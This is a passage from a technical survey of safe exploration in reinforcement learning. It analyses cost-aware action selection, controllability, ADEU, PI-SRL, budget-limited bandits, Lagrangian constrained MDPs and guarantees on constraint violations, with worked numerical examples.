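$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau} - \kappa\,Q_C(s,a)\right)$$

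Each unit of cost then reduces an action's odds by the same factor at every temperature.

The two formulas also lead to different final policies. As the temperature falls towards zero, an agent using w settles on the action with the highest Q − wQ_C, so the cost term permanently changes its goal. An agent using κ settles on the action with the highest Q, because value eventually outweighs any fixed cost term. The κ formula therefore suits designers who are worried only about harm during learning, but those who want a cautious final policy need w.

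Geibel and Wysotzki's trade-off between reward and the probability of failure works like the formula with w. As García and Fernández present it, the score of a state is

$$V_\xi(s) = \xi V(s) - \rho(s)$$

where ρ(s) is the probability of ending in an error state and ξ is the weight on reward. This ranks states in the same way as subtracting ρ(s)/ξ from V(s), so a small ξ corresponds to a high price on failure. At ξ = 0, only the probability of failure counts.

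### Avoiding unpredictable actions

An agent without a cost signal can still avoid actions whose results it predicts badly. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, define the controllability of an action as minus its average absolute TD error:

$$C(s,a) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\delta|\;\middle|\;s,a\right]$$

The agent estimates it by moving C(s,a) towards −|δ| after each step, and then picks the action with the highest

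$$Q(s,a) + \omega\,C(s,a)$$

where ω sets the strength of the preference for predictable actions. VDBE uses the same errors for the opposite purpose, since it explores more in a state after a large error. Gehring and Precup instead assume that in a dangerous environment a large error is a reason to stay away.

The test used an 18-by-18 grid with "slippery" patches. An ordinary move earns −1, while a move out of a slippery cell earns a random reward between −12 and 10, which also averages −1. An agent that maximizes only expected reward therefore has no reason to avoid the patches. But the random reward's absolute deviation from its average is 5.5, which makes the patches much less controllable than the rest of the grid. The agent identified the patches correctly and learned faster than ordinary SARSA, with less variable returns. Intermediate values of ω worked best.

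A more realistic test used a simulated helicopter that has to hover in changing winds. Gehring and Precup gave it 256 possible actions and ran each version 50 times. They tuned the other settings for the version without controllability, which favoured that version. Even so, both versions with controllability kept the helicopter in the air significantly longer. With ω at 50, the agent improved very quickly at first, but then became too cautious and ended with a worse policy than it could have reached. Gehring and Precup suggest reducing ω over time.

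They explain that one bad action can crash a helicopter, while flying requires many good ones. An agent that stays in the air also gets more opportunities to learn, and it can usually return to a situation later instead of trying a risky action immediately. This argument supports caution when the agent can wait, so it wouldn't apply to an opportunity that comes only once.

Controllability is still a poor substitute for a cost estimate. As with VDBE, the errors vanish once the agent fully expects a harm, so an action that always causes the same damage counts as fully controllable. Then only the action's Q-value discourages the agent from taking it, and only if the reward includes the damage. Gehring and Precup also kept epsilon-greedy exploration in their tests, with an epsilon of 0.1 on the grid and 0.05 for the helicopter. Controllability affected which action counted as best, but the agent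 still chose its random moves without regard to danger.

Fozi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Adaptive Entropy Regularization*, apply a similar idea to the temperature. Their agent predicts the distribution of its total reward, lowers the temperature when the variance of that distribution exceeds an upper threshold, and raises it when the variance falls below a lower one. They describe the variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it also includes aleatoric uncertainty. Large gains can also raise the variance, so the agent may explore less where nothing can go wrong.

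### Setting the spread around the current policy

With continuous controls such as steering angles, exploration usually means adding random noise to the action that the policy recommends. A small amount of noise keeps the agent close to its current behaviour. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, use this in a framework called ADEU, where the agent draws its action from

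$$a \sim D\big(\pi(s),\, g(f(s))\big)$$

The distribution D is centred on the current policy's action π(s). Its spread depends on f(s), a measure of uncertainty about the state, and the function g keeps the spread within reasonable limits. D can be a normal distribution for continuous controls or a multinomial distribution for discrete actions.

The basic version of ADEU explores more where the agent is more uncertain, so that the agent can follow a path it already knows and explore from the end of it. With four actions and a fixed epsilon of 0.1, an epsilon-greedy agent has less than a 1% chance of following a known 60-step path without a random deviation, and on a path between holes a deviation can end the episode. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis tested ADEU on a grid of 1,500 by 1,500 cells with a single safe path to the goal. Using visit counts to measure uncertainty, ADEU learned the path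 in 4,515 episodes. An agent that favoured actions with uncertain values needed 16,800 episodes, and epsilon-greedy Q-learning had not learned the path after 30,000.

Less exploration in familiar states is not the same as less exploration in dangerous ones, so the framework also has a version based on cost:

$$a \sim D\left(\pi(s),\, g\!\left(\frac{1}{f_{\text{safety}}(s)}\right)\right)$$

Here f_safety(s) is the expected cost of the state, based on its costliest action, and the agent learns it from experience. Much as in the equal-harm rule, the spread is wide where the expected cost is low and narrow where it is high. A single costly action again reduces exploration of the harmless actions in the same state. With this version, the agent keeps exploring in safe states even after it has learned all it can there. In a grid test, it avoided all violations but earned almost no reward.

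A third version combines the two measures:

$$a \sim D\left(\pi(s),\, g\!\left(\frac{f_{\text{uncertainty}}(s)}{\lambda\, f_{\text{safety}}(s)}\right)\right)$$

A rule that divides uncertainty by expected cost explores most where the agent is uncertain and the expected cost is low. If uncertainty is 2 and λ is 1, the ratio is 4 at an expected cost of 0.5 and 0.08 at an expected cost of 25.

The factor λ is meant to strengthen the safety term when danger is high. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis give the example of setting λ to the highest action value in the state when the expected cost exceeds that value, and to 1 otherwise. If the highest value is 10 and the expected cost is 25, λ is 10 and the ratio drops from 0.08 to 0.008. But if the highest value is 0.1 and the expected cost is 0.5, λ is 0.1, which raises the ratio from 4 to 40 and makes the agent explore more. In the cliff-walking grid,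 every action value is negative, so the formula would give a negative spread. This choice of λ therefore works only when the highest value is above 1 and costs and rewards have comparable units.

The function g can also undo much of the protection. In their robot experiments, which did not use the cost-based versions, Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis set

$$g(f) = 0.2 \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

For positive inputs, this function stays between 0.1 and 0.2. With the cost-based version, the spread would be about 0.2 at an expected cost of 0.05 and about 0.1 at an expected cost of 25. The equal-harm rule would reduce exploration by a factor of 500 for the same difference in cost. The agent will stay close to its known behaviour in dangerous states only if g approaches zero as the expected cost grows.

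ADEU needs an initial safe policy if the agent has to learn the costs itself, because a narrow spread makes the agent repeat π(s) whether or not that action is safe. If the policy drives towards a wall, high expected cost makes the agent drive towards it more reliably. In the safety experiments, Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis trained the agents beforehand on a safe policy for the states next to the forbidden ones, which requires someone to know where the forbidden states are. If a mentor can identify unsafe states, the designer can set f(s) low in those states and supply the policy to follow.

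### Small changes to a known safe behaviour

García and Fernández's PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning) gradually improves a baseline controller that is safe but performs poorly. It treats a state as risky if the agent has experienced nothing similar and, unlike the cost-based rules above, doesn't estimate an action's cost.

The agent begins by imitating the baseline. It stores cases, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and an estimated value. A new state counts as known if it lies within a distance θ of a stored one. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states when the baseline is in control. In a known state, the agent copies the action from the nearest case. In an unknown state, the baseline acts and the agent stores the result as a new case. After 40 to 50 episodes in the parking task, the agent acted almost entirely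 from its own cases.

The agent then tries to improve on its stored actions. In a known state, it takes the stored action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which García and Fernández call the risk parameter. If the noise takes it into an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the agent is back in a known one. The agent learns only from episodes whose total reward was within 5% of the best so far. It replaces a stored action only if the new one turned out better than expected (a positive TD error). Bad episodes therefore cannot degrade the stored policy, although the agent still suffers the damage they cause.

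In the parking task, a car moves at constant speed and the agent controls only the steering. The baseline takes the long way around an obstacle and earns an average reward of 4.75 per attempt. García and Fernández ran 500 attempts at each value of σ and repeated this ten times. With σ at 0.0009, the car never hit anything, but its performance improved only slightly. With σ at 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and earned about 6.1 per attempt. However, it had 78.8 collisions on average, or about one in every six attempts. A σ of 0.9 caused many more collisions and lowered the reward.

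The helicopter results were better. The baseline scored about −78,000 per episode, where scores closer to zero are better. Over 5,000 episodes, a σ of 0.0009 produced an average score of about −36,000 with no crashes. A σ of 0.009 raised the average to about −15,100, with a small number of crashes. An evolutionary method that had won a helicopter competition scored slightly better, about −14,300, but crashed significantly more often.

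Pole balancing suggests why agents can improve more safely in some tasks than in others. At the setting that earned the most reward, the agent failed in 126 of the first 4,000 episodes (3.2%) and 117 of the next 8,000 (1.5%). The reward is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is in the middle of the track, which is also where the agent is furthest from failure. Learning to earn more reward therefore made the agent safer, and the same is true of hovering close to a target. In the parking task, by contrast, the improved routes passed closer to the obstacle than the baseline had.

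The right σ depends on the units of the actions. The best setting was 0.00009 for pole balancing and 90 for the business game, where the agent runs a company and sets quantities such as prices and advertising budgets. García and Fernández recommend starting with a very low σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too great. This search can therefore cause some of the harm the method is supposed to prevent.

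García and Fernández also compared PI-SRL with Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which has to experience failures before it can estimate their probability. Estimating that probability took about 6,000 episodes in pole balancing and 3,000 with the helicopter. In the business game, the company went bankrupt too rarely for the agent to learn the risk at all. PI-SRL doesn't have this problem because it can measure unfamiliarity without any failures. Both methods started from the same safe policy, but García and Fernández had to adapt Geibel and Wysotzki's method to continuous actions, so they did not compare PI-SRL with the original algorithm.

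The starting policy also affects the result. When García and Fernández started the helicopter with a policy that crashed occasionally, it still learned to hover nearly optimally, but it crashed more while learning. When they started it with a policy that crashed in almost every episode, it improved but stopped at a much worse level of performance.

### Underestimated costs

All the cost-based rules explore too much when the estimated cost is too low. Under the equal-harm rule, if the true cost is 25 but the estimate is 0.05, epsilon is 0.2 and the expected harm per visit is 5 instead of the intended 0.01. A new agent whose cost estimates all start at zero explores at the maximum rate everywhere. Under cost-adjusted softmax with w and τ both at 1, an agent that estimates a cost of 0 for an action whose true cost is 5 takes that action at about 148 times the intended odds.

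An agent that explores costly actions less often takes longer to correct an overestimate of cost than an underestimate. If it wrongly believes that an action costs 100, it may try that action only once in 10,000 visits to a state, so it rarely gets evidence of the mistake. It corrects underestimates faster, but only by taking the action and incurring the harm.

Even cost estimates that are correct on average lead to too much harm under the equal-harm rule, because epsilon is inversely proportional to the estimated cost. Suppose the true cost is 25 and the estimate is equally likely to be 12.5 or 37.5. Expected harm is twice the target with the low estimate and two-thirds of the target with the high one, so it averages a third above the target. A designer can compensate by starting with high cost estimates or adding a margin for uncertainty, but both slow learning.

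Controllability has the same weakness in a new environment. Since absolute errors can't be negative, zero is the highest controllability possible, and an untried action whose estimate starts at zero looks perfectly predictable. PI-SRL avoids this mistake by treating unfamiliar states as risky, but García and Fernández warn that a wrong value of θ can make the agent treat an unknown state as known, leading to damage. The environment can also change after the agent has learned its cases. When they tripled the random noise in the car's steering, the car repeatedly hit the wall under a policy that had been free of collisions, even with σ at zero.

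### When the costly action is the best one

Sometimes the action with the highest value is also the costly one, like a drug that works well but has serious side effects. An epsilon based on c(s) then keeps the agent on the costly action. Suppose the greedy action costs 10 each time and the three alternatives cost nothing. A random action costs 2.5 on average, so with h at 0.01 the equal-harm rule sets epsilon to 0.004. The agent takes the costly action 99.7% of the time and causes nearly 10 units of harm per visit, compared with 2.5 if it chose at random. ADEU's cost-based version has the same problem, because it keeps the agent closest to its current policy where the expected cost is highest.

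The equal-harm rule should therefore use the extra cost of exploring, which is the average cost of a random action minus the cost of the greedy one. If the difference is negative, as it is here, exploration reduces harm and its only drawback is the reward it forgoes. But the rule controls only the harm from exploring. To limit the harm of the greedy action as well, the designer has to change the objective or cap total cost.

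Cost-adjusted softmax makes the opposite mistake if the agent doesn't yet know how good the costly action is. Suppose that action has a true value of 30 and a cost of 15, and the only alternative has a value of 10 and no cost. With w at 1, the designer considers the costly action better, with a net value of 15 compared with 10. But if the agent initially estimates both values at 10, its odds of trying the costly action at temperature 1 are about 1 in 3.3 million, so it will probably never discover that the action is better. Using κ instead of w doesn't help, because with κ at 1 the odds of the first trial would be just as low.

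PI-SRL can reach better actions only through small changes. In the parking task, where steering ranges from −1 to 1 and σ is 0.09, the agent changes its steering by over 0.5 fewer than once in ten million steps. It can move further by replacing stored actions repeatedly, but each replacement has to turn out better than expected. Small changes at many steps can also add up to a very different path, which is how the car found the route on the other side of the obstacle. A single decision, such as whether to give the drug, has no intermediate options through which the agent could move gradually.

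### Danger further ahead

An action can be harmless in itself but lead to a state where harm is unavoidable. Suppose a robot can step onto an icy slope at no immediate cost, but then slides for three steps and hits a wall whatever it does, causing damage of 100. A rule based on immediate costs explores at the maximum rate at the top of the slope. With a cap of 0.2 and four actions, the robot steps onto the ice on one visit in 20, for an expected harm of 5 per visit. The same rule reduces exploration just before the wall, where no action can prevent the crash.

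ADEU has this weakness because it defines f_safety from the cost of individual actions, not from total future cost. A critic that estimates future cost would estimate a cost of 100 for the step onto the ice, and the equal-harm rule would then set epsilon to 0.0004 at the top. However, the critic may need many accidents to learn this. With a step size of 0.1, no discounting and estimates that start at zero, each slide carries the cost back by only one step. After four slides, the estimated cost of stepping onto the ice would be only 0.01, so the agent would still explore at the maximum rate.

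Gehring and Precup speed this up in two ways. They include the next action's controllability in the estimate, so that an action also looks bad if it leads to unpredictable actions, and they use eligibility traces, which pass each error back to several earlier steps at once. They tested these techniques on a task where several states look identical to the agent. The task has two equally long routes to the goal, but one contains a state that the agent can recognise. An agent using controllability learned to prefer that route sooner, although a very large ω slowed learning by discouraging exploration.

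PI-SRL relies on the baseline to recover from dangerous situations. García and Fernández assume only that the baseline makes an accident less likely in unknown states. Even this assumption fails on the icy slope, because the robot recognises the unknown state only once it is already sliding. A baseline that has only operated on safe ground may have no useful response, and exploring less after that point cannot prevent the collision.

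## Exploration with prices and budgets

The equal-harm rule limits the expected harm of exploring on each visit to a state, but over a long enough run the total can exceed any limit. A designer who cares about the total can give the agent a budget, or put a price on cost so that the agent weighs each cost against the reward it brings. Both approaches are easiest to understand in bandit problems.

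### Reward per unit of cost

*ε–First Policies for Budget–Limited Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues, 2010) introduced a bandit problem in which every pull of an arm has a cost and the agent must stop when its budget runs out. Earlier models limited only the spending on exploration, but in this one a single budget covers both exploring and using what the agent has learned. The paper's example is a company that rents advertising banners on several websites at different prices, without knowing how many visitors will click on each.

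If the agent knew the average rewards, it would face a knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable combination of items that fits a limited capacity. A good approximate method ranks the arms by reward per unit of cost, pulls the top arm as often as the budget allows, and spends what is left on the next arm that still fits. Suppose arm X earns 9 and costs 4, arm Y earns 1.5 and costs 1, and arm Z earns 2 and costs 1. Their ratios are 2.25, 1.5 and 2. With a budget of 15, the agent pulls X three times and Z three times, and earns 33. To do this, it has to rank Y and Z correctly as well as identify X as the best arm. If it slightly misjudges their rewards, estimating 1.76 for Y and 1.74 for Z, it spends the last 3 units on Y and earns 31.5.

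The ranking can fail when the budget is small. With 6 units to spend, an agent that pulls X once earns 9 and has 2 units left over. If another arm earned 6.6 and cost 3, two pulls of it would earn 13.2, although its ratio of 2.2 is lower than X's 2.25.

Tran-Thanh and colleagues' epsilon-first rule first spends a share ε of the budget on exploration, pulling all the arms in turn until that share is gone, and then follows the ranking. With a budget of 600 and an ε of 0.1, the agent can pull X, Y and Z ten times each. X takes 40 of the 60 units because the rule equalises the number of pulls rather than the spending.

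With k arms, rewards between 0 and 1 and costs above 1, the expected reward lost relative to the best combination is at most

$$2 + \varepsilon B D_{\max} + 2B\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\beta}{\lfloor \varepsilon B/\sum_j c_j\rfloor}}$$

with probability (1 − β)^k. Here B is the budget, c_j is the cost of arm j, and D_max is the difference between the highest and lowest ratios. The middle term is the price of exploring, which grows with epsilon, and the last term is the price of inaccurate estimates, which shrinks. Balancing the two gives an epsilon proportional to B^(−1/3) and a loss proportional to B^(2/3), so a budget a thousand times larger calls for a tenth of the exploration share.

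However, the bound is loose. For six arms that cost 3 each, a budget of 4,000, an epsilon of 0.1 and a β of 0.01, the bound on the loss is more than 3,600, while no policy could earn more than about 1,333.

Tran-Thanh and colleagues compared epsilon-first (epsilon = 0.1) with a version of epsilon-greedy that picks the arm with the best ratio of reward to cost and explores less over time. On six arms with similar costs, the two did about equally well. Epsilon-first lost 50% less than epsilon-greedy when the costs were diverse and 80% less when they were extremely diverse, though the paper's abstract gives 50% as the maximum. In one run with a budget of 3,500, the best plan was to pull an arm costing 150 units 23 times and spend the rest on cheap arms, but epsilon-greedy never tried the 150-unit arm.

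Two years later, the same group replaced the separate exploration phase. In *Knapsack based Optimal Policies for Budget-Limited Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues, 2012), the simpler of two methods pulls the arm with the highest

$$\frac{\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}}{c_i}$$

where μ̂ is the arm's average reward so far, n is its number of trials and t is the current round. The square root is an uncertainty bonus. After 1,000 rounds, an arm with 20 trials has a bonus of 0.83, which adds 0.83 to its score if it costs 1 but only 0.083 if it costs 10. Uncertainty about an expensive arm therefore attracts the agent less.

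The regret of this method grows with the logarithm of the budget B. Raising the budget from a thousand to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies B^(2/3) by a hundred. The other method, KUBE, solves the whole knapsack problem using optimistic reward estimates and draws its next arm from the solution. KUBE performed up to 40% better in the experiments but required more computation.

Costs can also be random, as when an advertiser bids for a search keyword and cannot predict the final price. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2016), in *Best Action Selection in a Stochastic Environment*, studied how to find the action with the best ratio of expected reward to expected cost after a fixed number of trials. The probability of choosing the wrong action falls exponentially with the number of trials, even if the agent tries all the actions in turn. One of their methods divides an optimistic estimate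 of the reward by an optimistic (low) estimate of the cost. This draws the agent towards actions whose costs are still uncertain, which is reasonable when the cost is money but dangerous when it is injury.

### Paying to see the reward

In the problems above, the agent always sees the reward of the arm it pulls. In *The Price of Knowledge*, Schur, Lago and Fiez study bandits in which seeing the reward is optional and costs extra. An advertiser may need a randomised trial to find out whether an advertisement worked. A developer of generative AI may need a human to evaluate each answer, which is cheap for a short factual reply and expensive for a long mathematical derivation. In each round the agent chooses an action x, then decides whether to pay a known fee c(x) to observe the reward. Its regret is the reward it forgoes plus the fees it pays.

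Schur and colleagues prove that the agent can buy all its observations first and then commit to one action without increasing its expected regret. In any policy that mixes observed and unobserved rounds, the agent learns nothing from the unobserved ones, and the reward distributions don't change over time, so moving all the observed rounds to the front doesn't change what it learns. For the remaining rounds, the agent can draw one action at random from those the original policy would have taken and repeat it to the end, with the same expected reward. For example, if the original policy would have taken action 1 in 60 unobserved rounds and action 2 in 20, the new policy commits to action 1 with probability 0.75 and to action 2 with probability 0.25.

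The proof assumes that rewards stay the same over time, since an agent that has stopped observing wouldn't notice a change. It also assumes that the agent learns nothing without paying to observe, which is false if an accident is visible anyway. The two policies are also equal only on average, because committing to one action drawn at random makes the outcome depend on that action alone rather than on a mixture of actions.

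How much the agent should expect to lose depends on a measure of difficulty. For an action whose average reward is Δ below the best, it is

$$\Delta_c = \frac{\Delta + c}{\Delta^2}$$

To distinguish an action from the best one, the agent needs a number of observations proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap in expected reward. With each observation, it loses Δ in expected reward and pays the fee c, so the difficulty scales as (Δ + c)/Δ². With a gap of 0.1, raising the fee from 0 to 1 raises the difficulty from 10 to 110. With a gap of 1, the same increase raises it from 1 to 2. Fees matter most when actions are nearly equal, because the agent then needs many observations and pays the fee for each.

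The agent also has to observe the best action, which adds a term c/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest gap between it and any other action. For two actions with a gap of 0.1 and a fee of 1 each, the total is 210, compared with 10 if observations are free.

One of the paper's algorithms, GP-C-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for each action's reward. It compares the action with the highest lower limit to the most promising challenger, and pays to observe whichever of the two is more uncertain. It stops buying when the challenger can no longer be better by more than a small threshold. If the actions are independent and the number of rounds T is large enough, its regret is at most

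$$16\,\beta_T(\sigma^2+1)\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\right)\sum_x \Delta_c(x)$$

provided that the confidence intervals hold. Here σ measures the noise in the rewards and β_T sets the width of the intervals. Schur and colleagues also prove that no consistently good policy can do better in the long run than 2σ² ln T times the same sum, so the measure does capture the difficulty, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

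On a short run, the agent may do best to buy no observations. Suppose the two actions above have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the agent has 1,000 rounds. An agent that picks one action at random loses 50 points on average. If it first buys 25 observations of each action, it spends 50 points on fees and still has a 36% chance of picking the worse action, so its average total loss is about 87 points.

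If nobody knows the gaps beforehand, worst-case regret grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T when observations are free. The trade-off resembles that of epsilon-first. Making n observations costs an amount proportional to n and leaves an error proportional to 1/√n in every later round, so the total over T rounds is smallest when n is proportional to T^(2/3). A second algorithm, C3-GP, achieves this rate. It also uses the similarity between actions, so it can estimate the value of an expensive action from cheap observations of similar ones.

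In simulations with 50 actions and 2,000 rounds, both algorithms had lower total regret than two earlier methods. When Schur and colleagues raised the highest fee, C3-GP's regret hardly changed, while the others' regret rose. The comparison favours the new algorithms somewhat, because the earlier methods assume one fee for all actions and were run with the highest fee. One of the earlier methods also cannot use similarity between actions. In a test with data from a power plant, where fees ranged from 1 to 5, C3-GP again did best.

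He-Yueya, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Aware Near-Optimal Policy Learning*, also count the cost of learning, but they judge a method only by the cost of its experiments and the quality of its final policy. One of their algorithms picks, for each person, the action with the most uncertainty per unit of cost. To find out what helps defendants attend court, it would choose text messages over taxi rides unless the effect of the rides was much more uncertain. In simulations based on data about court appearances and voter turnout, their algorithms reached a policy of the same quality at much lower cost than methods that ignored cost. The paper also cites evidence from a related field that ranking by gain per unit of cost can be suboptimal.

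### A price that adjusts itself

Ranking actions by reward per unit of cost makes sense when the budget runs out before the time does. When both are limited, the agent needs to put a price on each unit of budget. Suppose it has 100 rounds and can choose between a cheap action that earns 5 and costs 1 and an expensive one that earns 9 and costs 4. With a budget of 400 or more, it should always choose the expensive action, despite the worse ratio. With a budget of 100, it should always choose the cheap one. With a budget of 250, it should choose each action 50 times, earning 700. At that budget, replacing a cheap action with an expensive one adds 4 points of reward and 3 units of cost, so one more unit of budget is worth 4/3 of a point. If the agent subtracts that price for each unit of cost, the two actions are equally good, because 5 − 4/3 and 9 − 16/3 are both about 3.67.

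This price is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) likewise argues that the right rate for converting unspent budget into reward is the optimal multiplier, which is not always a simple ratio of reward to cost.

The multiplier carries over to constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), which can have many states. If V_π and C_π are the expected total reward and cost of a policy π, and d is the limit on cost, the Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price:

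$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ V_\pi - \lambda\,(C_\pi - d)$$

The agent alternates between improving its policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C_\pi - d)\bigr)$$

where η is a step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. The rule follows from calculus: as *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) derives, the slope of the inner maximum with respect to λ depends on exactly this gap between cost and limit. In deep reinforcement learning, designers add a cost critic and the multiplier to standard algorithms to get variants such as PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag, which *SGPC* (2026) lists. The multiplier plays the part of the weight w in cost-adjusted softmax, except that the designer sets the limit and the algorithm finds the weight.

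Suppose the agent in the example knows both actions exactly, has a cost limit of 2.5 per round, and starts with a price of 0 and a step size of 0.1. It first chooses the expensive action, which exceeds the limit by 1.5, so the price rises by 0.15 each round. After nine rounds the price is 1.35 and the agent switches to the cheap action. The price then drops to 1.2, the agent switches back, and it alternates from then on. Its average cost approaches the limit of 2.5.

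But the agent had to overspend by 13.5 units to raise the price. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) shows that, in general, the price (the multiplier) equals the step size times the net overspending since the price was last zero. With a step size of 0.5, the agent would overspend by only 3 units, but the price would swing between 0.75 and 1.5. Starting at a price of 2 would avoid the initial overspending, but the designer would need to know roughly what price to expect.

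Real agents make the swings worse because their policies and cost estimates take time to respond to a change in the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the multiplier as a feedback controller, like one that holds a machine at a set speed, and adds an estimate of the disturbances acting on the cost. It reports less oscillation in simulation but includes no tests on real robots.

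A single price on risk is also the same everywhere, whether the agent is on a cliff edge or in an open field. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for automated driving, learns a separate multiplier for each state. The multiplier is zero where the agent is safe, finite where the agent is at the limit, and infinite where no action can meet the limit. In practice, the method treats any multiplier above a threshold as infinite.

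A price changes which action the agent considers best, but it does not set the exploration rate. If the agent also takes random actions, their costs count against the same budget.

### Planning exploration within a cost allowance

An agent can instead plan its exploration and its spending together. *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and Poupart, 2012) does this by extending an algorithm called BEETLE. A Bayesian agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible environments and updates it with experience. For each state and action, BEETLE counts how often the action has led to each next state. These counts determine its best guess about where the action will lead and its confidence in that guess.

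BEETLE treats the unknown transition probabilities as a hidden part of the state. Planning therefore accounts for how the agent's beliefs will change as well as where the agent will go. An action that reveals something useful has a higher value, so BEETLE needs no epsilon-greedy exploration or uncertainty bonus. The exact calculation is too large, so BEETLE uses a sample of possible beliefs and approximates the rest.

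The extended version, CBEETLE, adds a cost function, a limit on the expected total cost, and a third quantity that the plan keeps track of. This is the admissible cost d, the amount the agent can still expect to spend without breaking the limit. It starts at the limit, and after an action with cost C it becomes

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C}{\gamma}$$

CBEETLE divides the remaining allowance by the discount factor γ because later costs count for less. With a γ of 0.99 and 50 units left, an action that costs 1 leaves 49.5 units, while a free action leaves 50.5. At each step, CBEETLE solves a small optimisation problem to find the mix of actions with the highest expected reward whose expected cost fits the allowance. It also splits the remaining allowance between the possible next states, giving more to those where spending brings more reward. The agent can therefore explore more boldly in the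 same state when its allowance is larger.

Kim and colleagues tested CBEETLE on two standard problems. In the first, a chain of five states, one action moves along the chain and earns 10 at the far end, while the other earns 2 anywhere. Each action has a 20% chance of slipping, which means it produces the other's effect. The first action costs 1, so an agent that always takes it has a discounted total cost of 100. The table gives averages over 200 trials for the version in which both actions have the same unknown chance of slipping. The last column gives the paper's "utopic" value, apparently what an agent could earn if it knew the environment.

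| Limit on cost | Average cost | Average reward | Utopic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 354.7 | 354.8 |
| 75 | 75.05 | 287.7 | 325.8 |
| 50 | 49.96 | 265.0 | 296.7 |
| 25 | 25.12 | 212.2 | 239.0 |

The agent stayed very close to each limit. Cutting the limit by a quarter should have reduced its reward by 8% but reduced it by 19%, so tight limits also made planning less effective. In a harder version with a separate slip probability for each action, the agent earned about the same reward at a limit of 75 and 3% less at limits of 50 and 25.

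The second problem is a maze with a battery, where the agent collects flags and brings them to a goal. Every action costs 1 except waiting at the recharging station. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that never waits has a total discounted cost of 20, so a limit of 20 has no effect. With a limit of 18, the agent's average cost was 17.96 and its average reward was 0.93, compared with 1.02 for ordinary BEETLE. The agent waited at the station between flags because waiting lets the allowance grow. Without waiting, the allowance would run out after about 44 moves. The agent also visited the station often before reaching the first flag, which Kim and colleagues attribute to exploring while it was still very uncertain about the dynamics.

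These agents had little to explore, since they knew everything about their environments except one or two slip probabilities. Planning was also slow, taking 2.4 minutes for the chain without a binding limit, over 80 minutes with a limit of 25, and more than 12 hours for the maze with a limit of 18. Kim and colleagues warn that approximation errors could still lead the agent to exceed its limit.

### Three promises about violations

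A proof that a method is safe may guarantee that its final policy meets the limit, that violations accumulate slowly during learning, or that none occur. The first guarantee does not rule out serious harm during training.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) concerns the final policy. In a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, its algorithm finds a policy that is within ε of the best reward and, with high probability, doesn't exceed the limit. It needs on the order of

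$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. The Slater constant ζ measures how much room the limit leaves, meaning how far below it the most cautious policy can stay. If the designer accepts a final policy that exceeds the limit by up to ε, the number falls to SAH³/ε². With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, an ε of 0.1 and a ζ of 1, that is about 40 million episodes with the small violation and 4 billion without it, ignoring constants.

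The room below the limit matters because the agent's estimates are never exact. To be sure of meeting the true limit, the agent has to plan for a stricter one, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) does in a related setting. If cost estimates can be off by 2 and the limit is 25, the agent has to aim for 23. If no policy can get that low, it first needs more data to shrink the error. The guarantee does not cover the costs of the billions of episodes before it takes effect.

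*Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) proves that, with high probability, both regret and total violation during learning grow with the square root of the number of episodes K. The theorem allows rewards to change between episodes, but it assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted combination of known models and requires a minimum number of episodes. Running a hundred times as many episodes therefore increases total violation about tenfold, while the average per episode falls to about a tenth.

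The meaning of such a total depends on whether episodes below the limit can cancel out violations, as they can in a weak measure but not in a strong one. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives the example of an agent that follows a safe policy in half of K episodes and an equally unsafe one in the other half. Its weak violation is 0 and its strong violation is K/2. The agent that alternated between the cheap and the expensive action has the same problem. After 1,000 rounds, its weak violation is at most 13.5, but its strong violation is about 757. The weak measure makes sense for spending, where a saving in one month can make up for overspending in another, but not for collisions, which later careful driving doesn't undo.

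According to *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), Efroni and colleagues achieved strong violation of order √T over T episodes in 2020, but their multiplier-based method controlled only the weak measure. A later multiplier method reached T^0.93. Over a million episodes, T^0.93 is about 380,000, while √T is 1,000. The 2024 paper designs a multiplier method to achieve √T. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) claims to keep strong violation nearly constant with safety margins that shrink over time.

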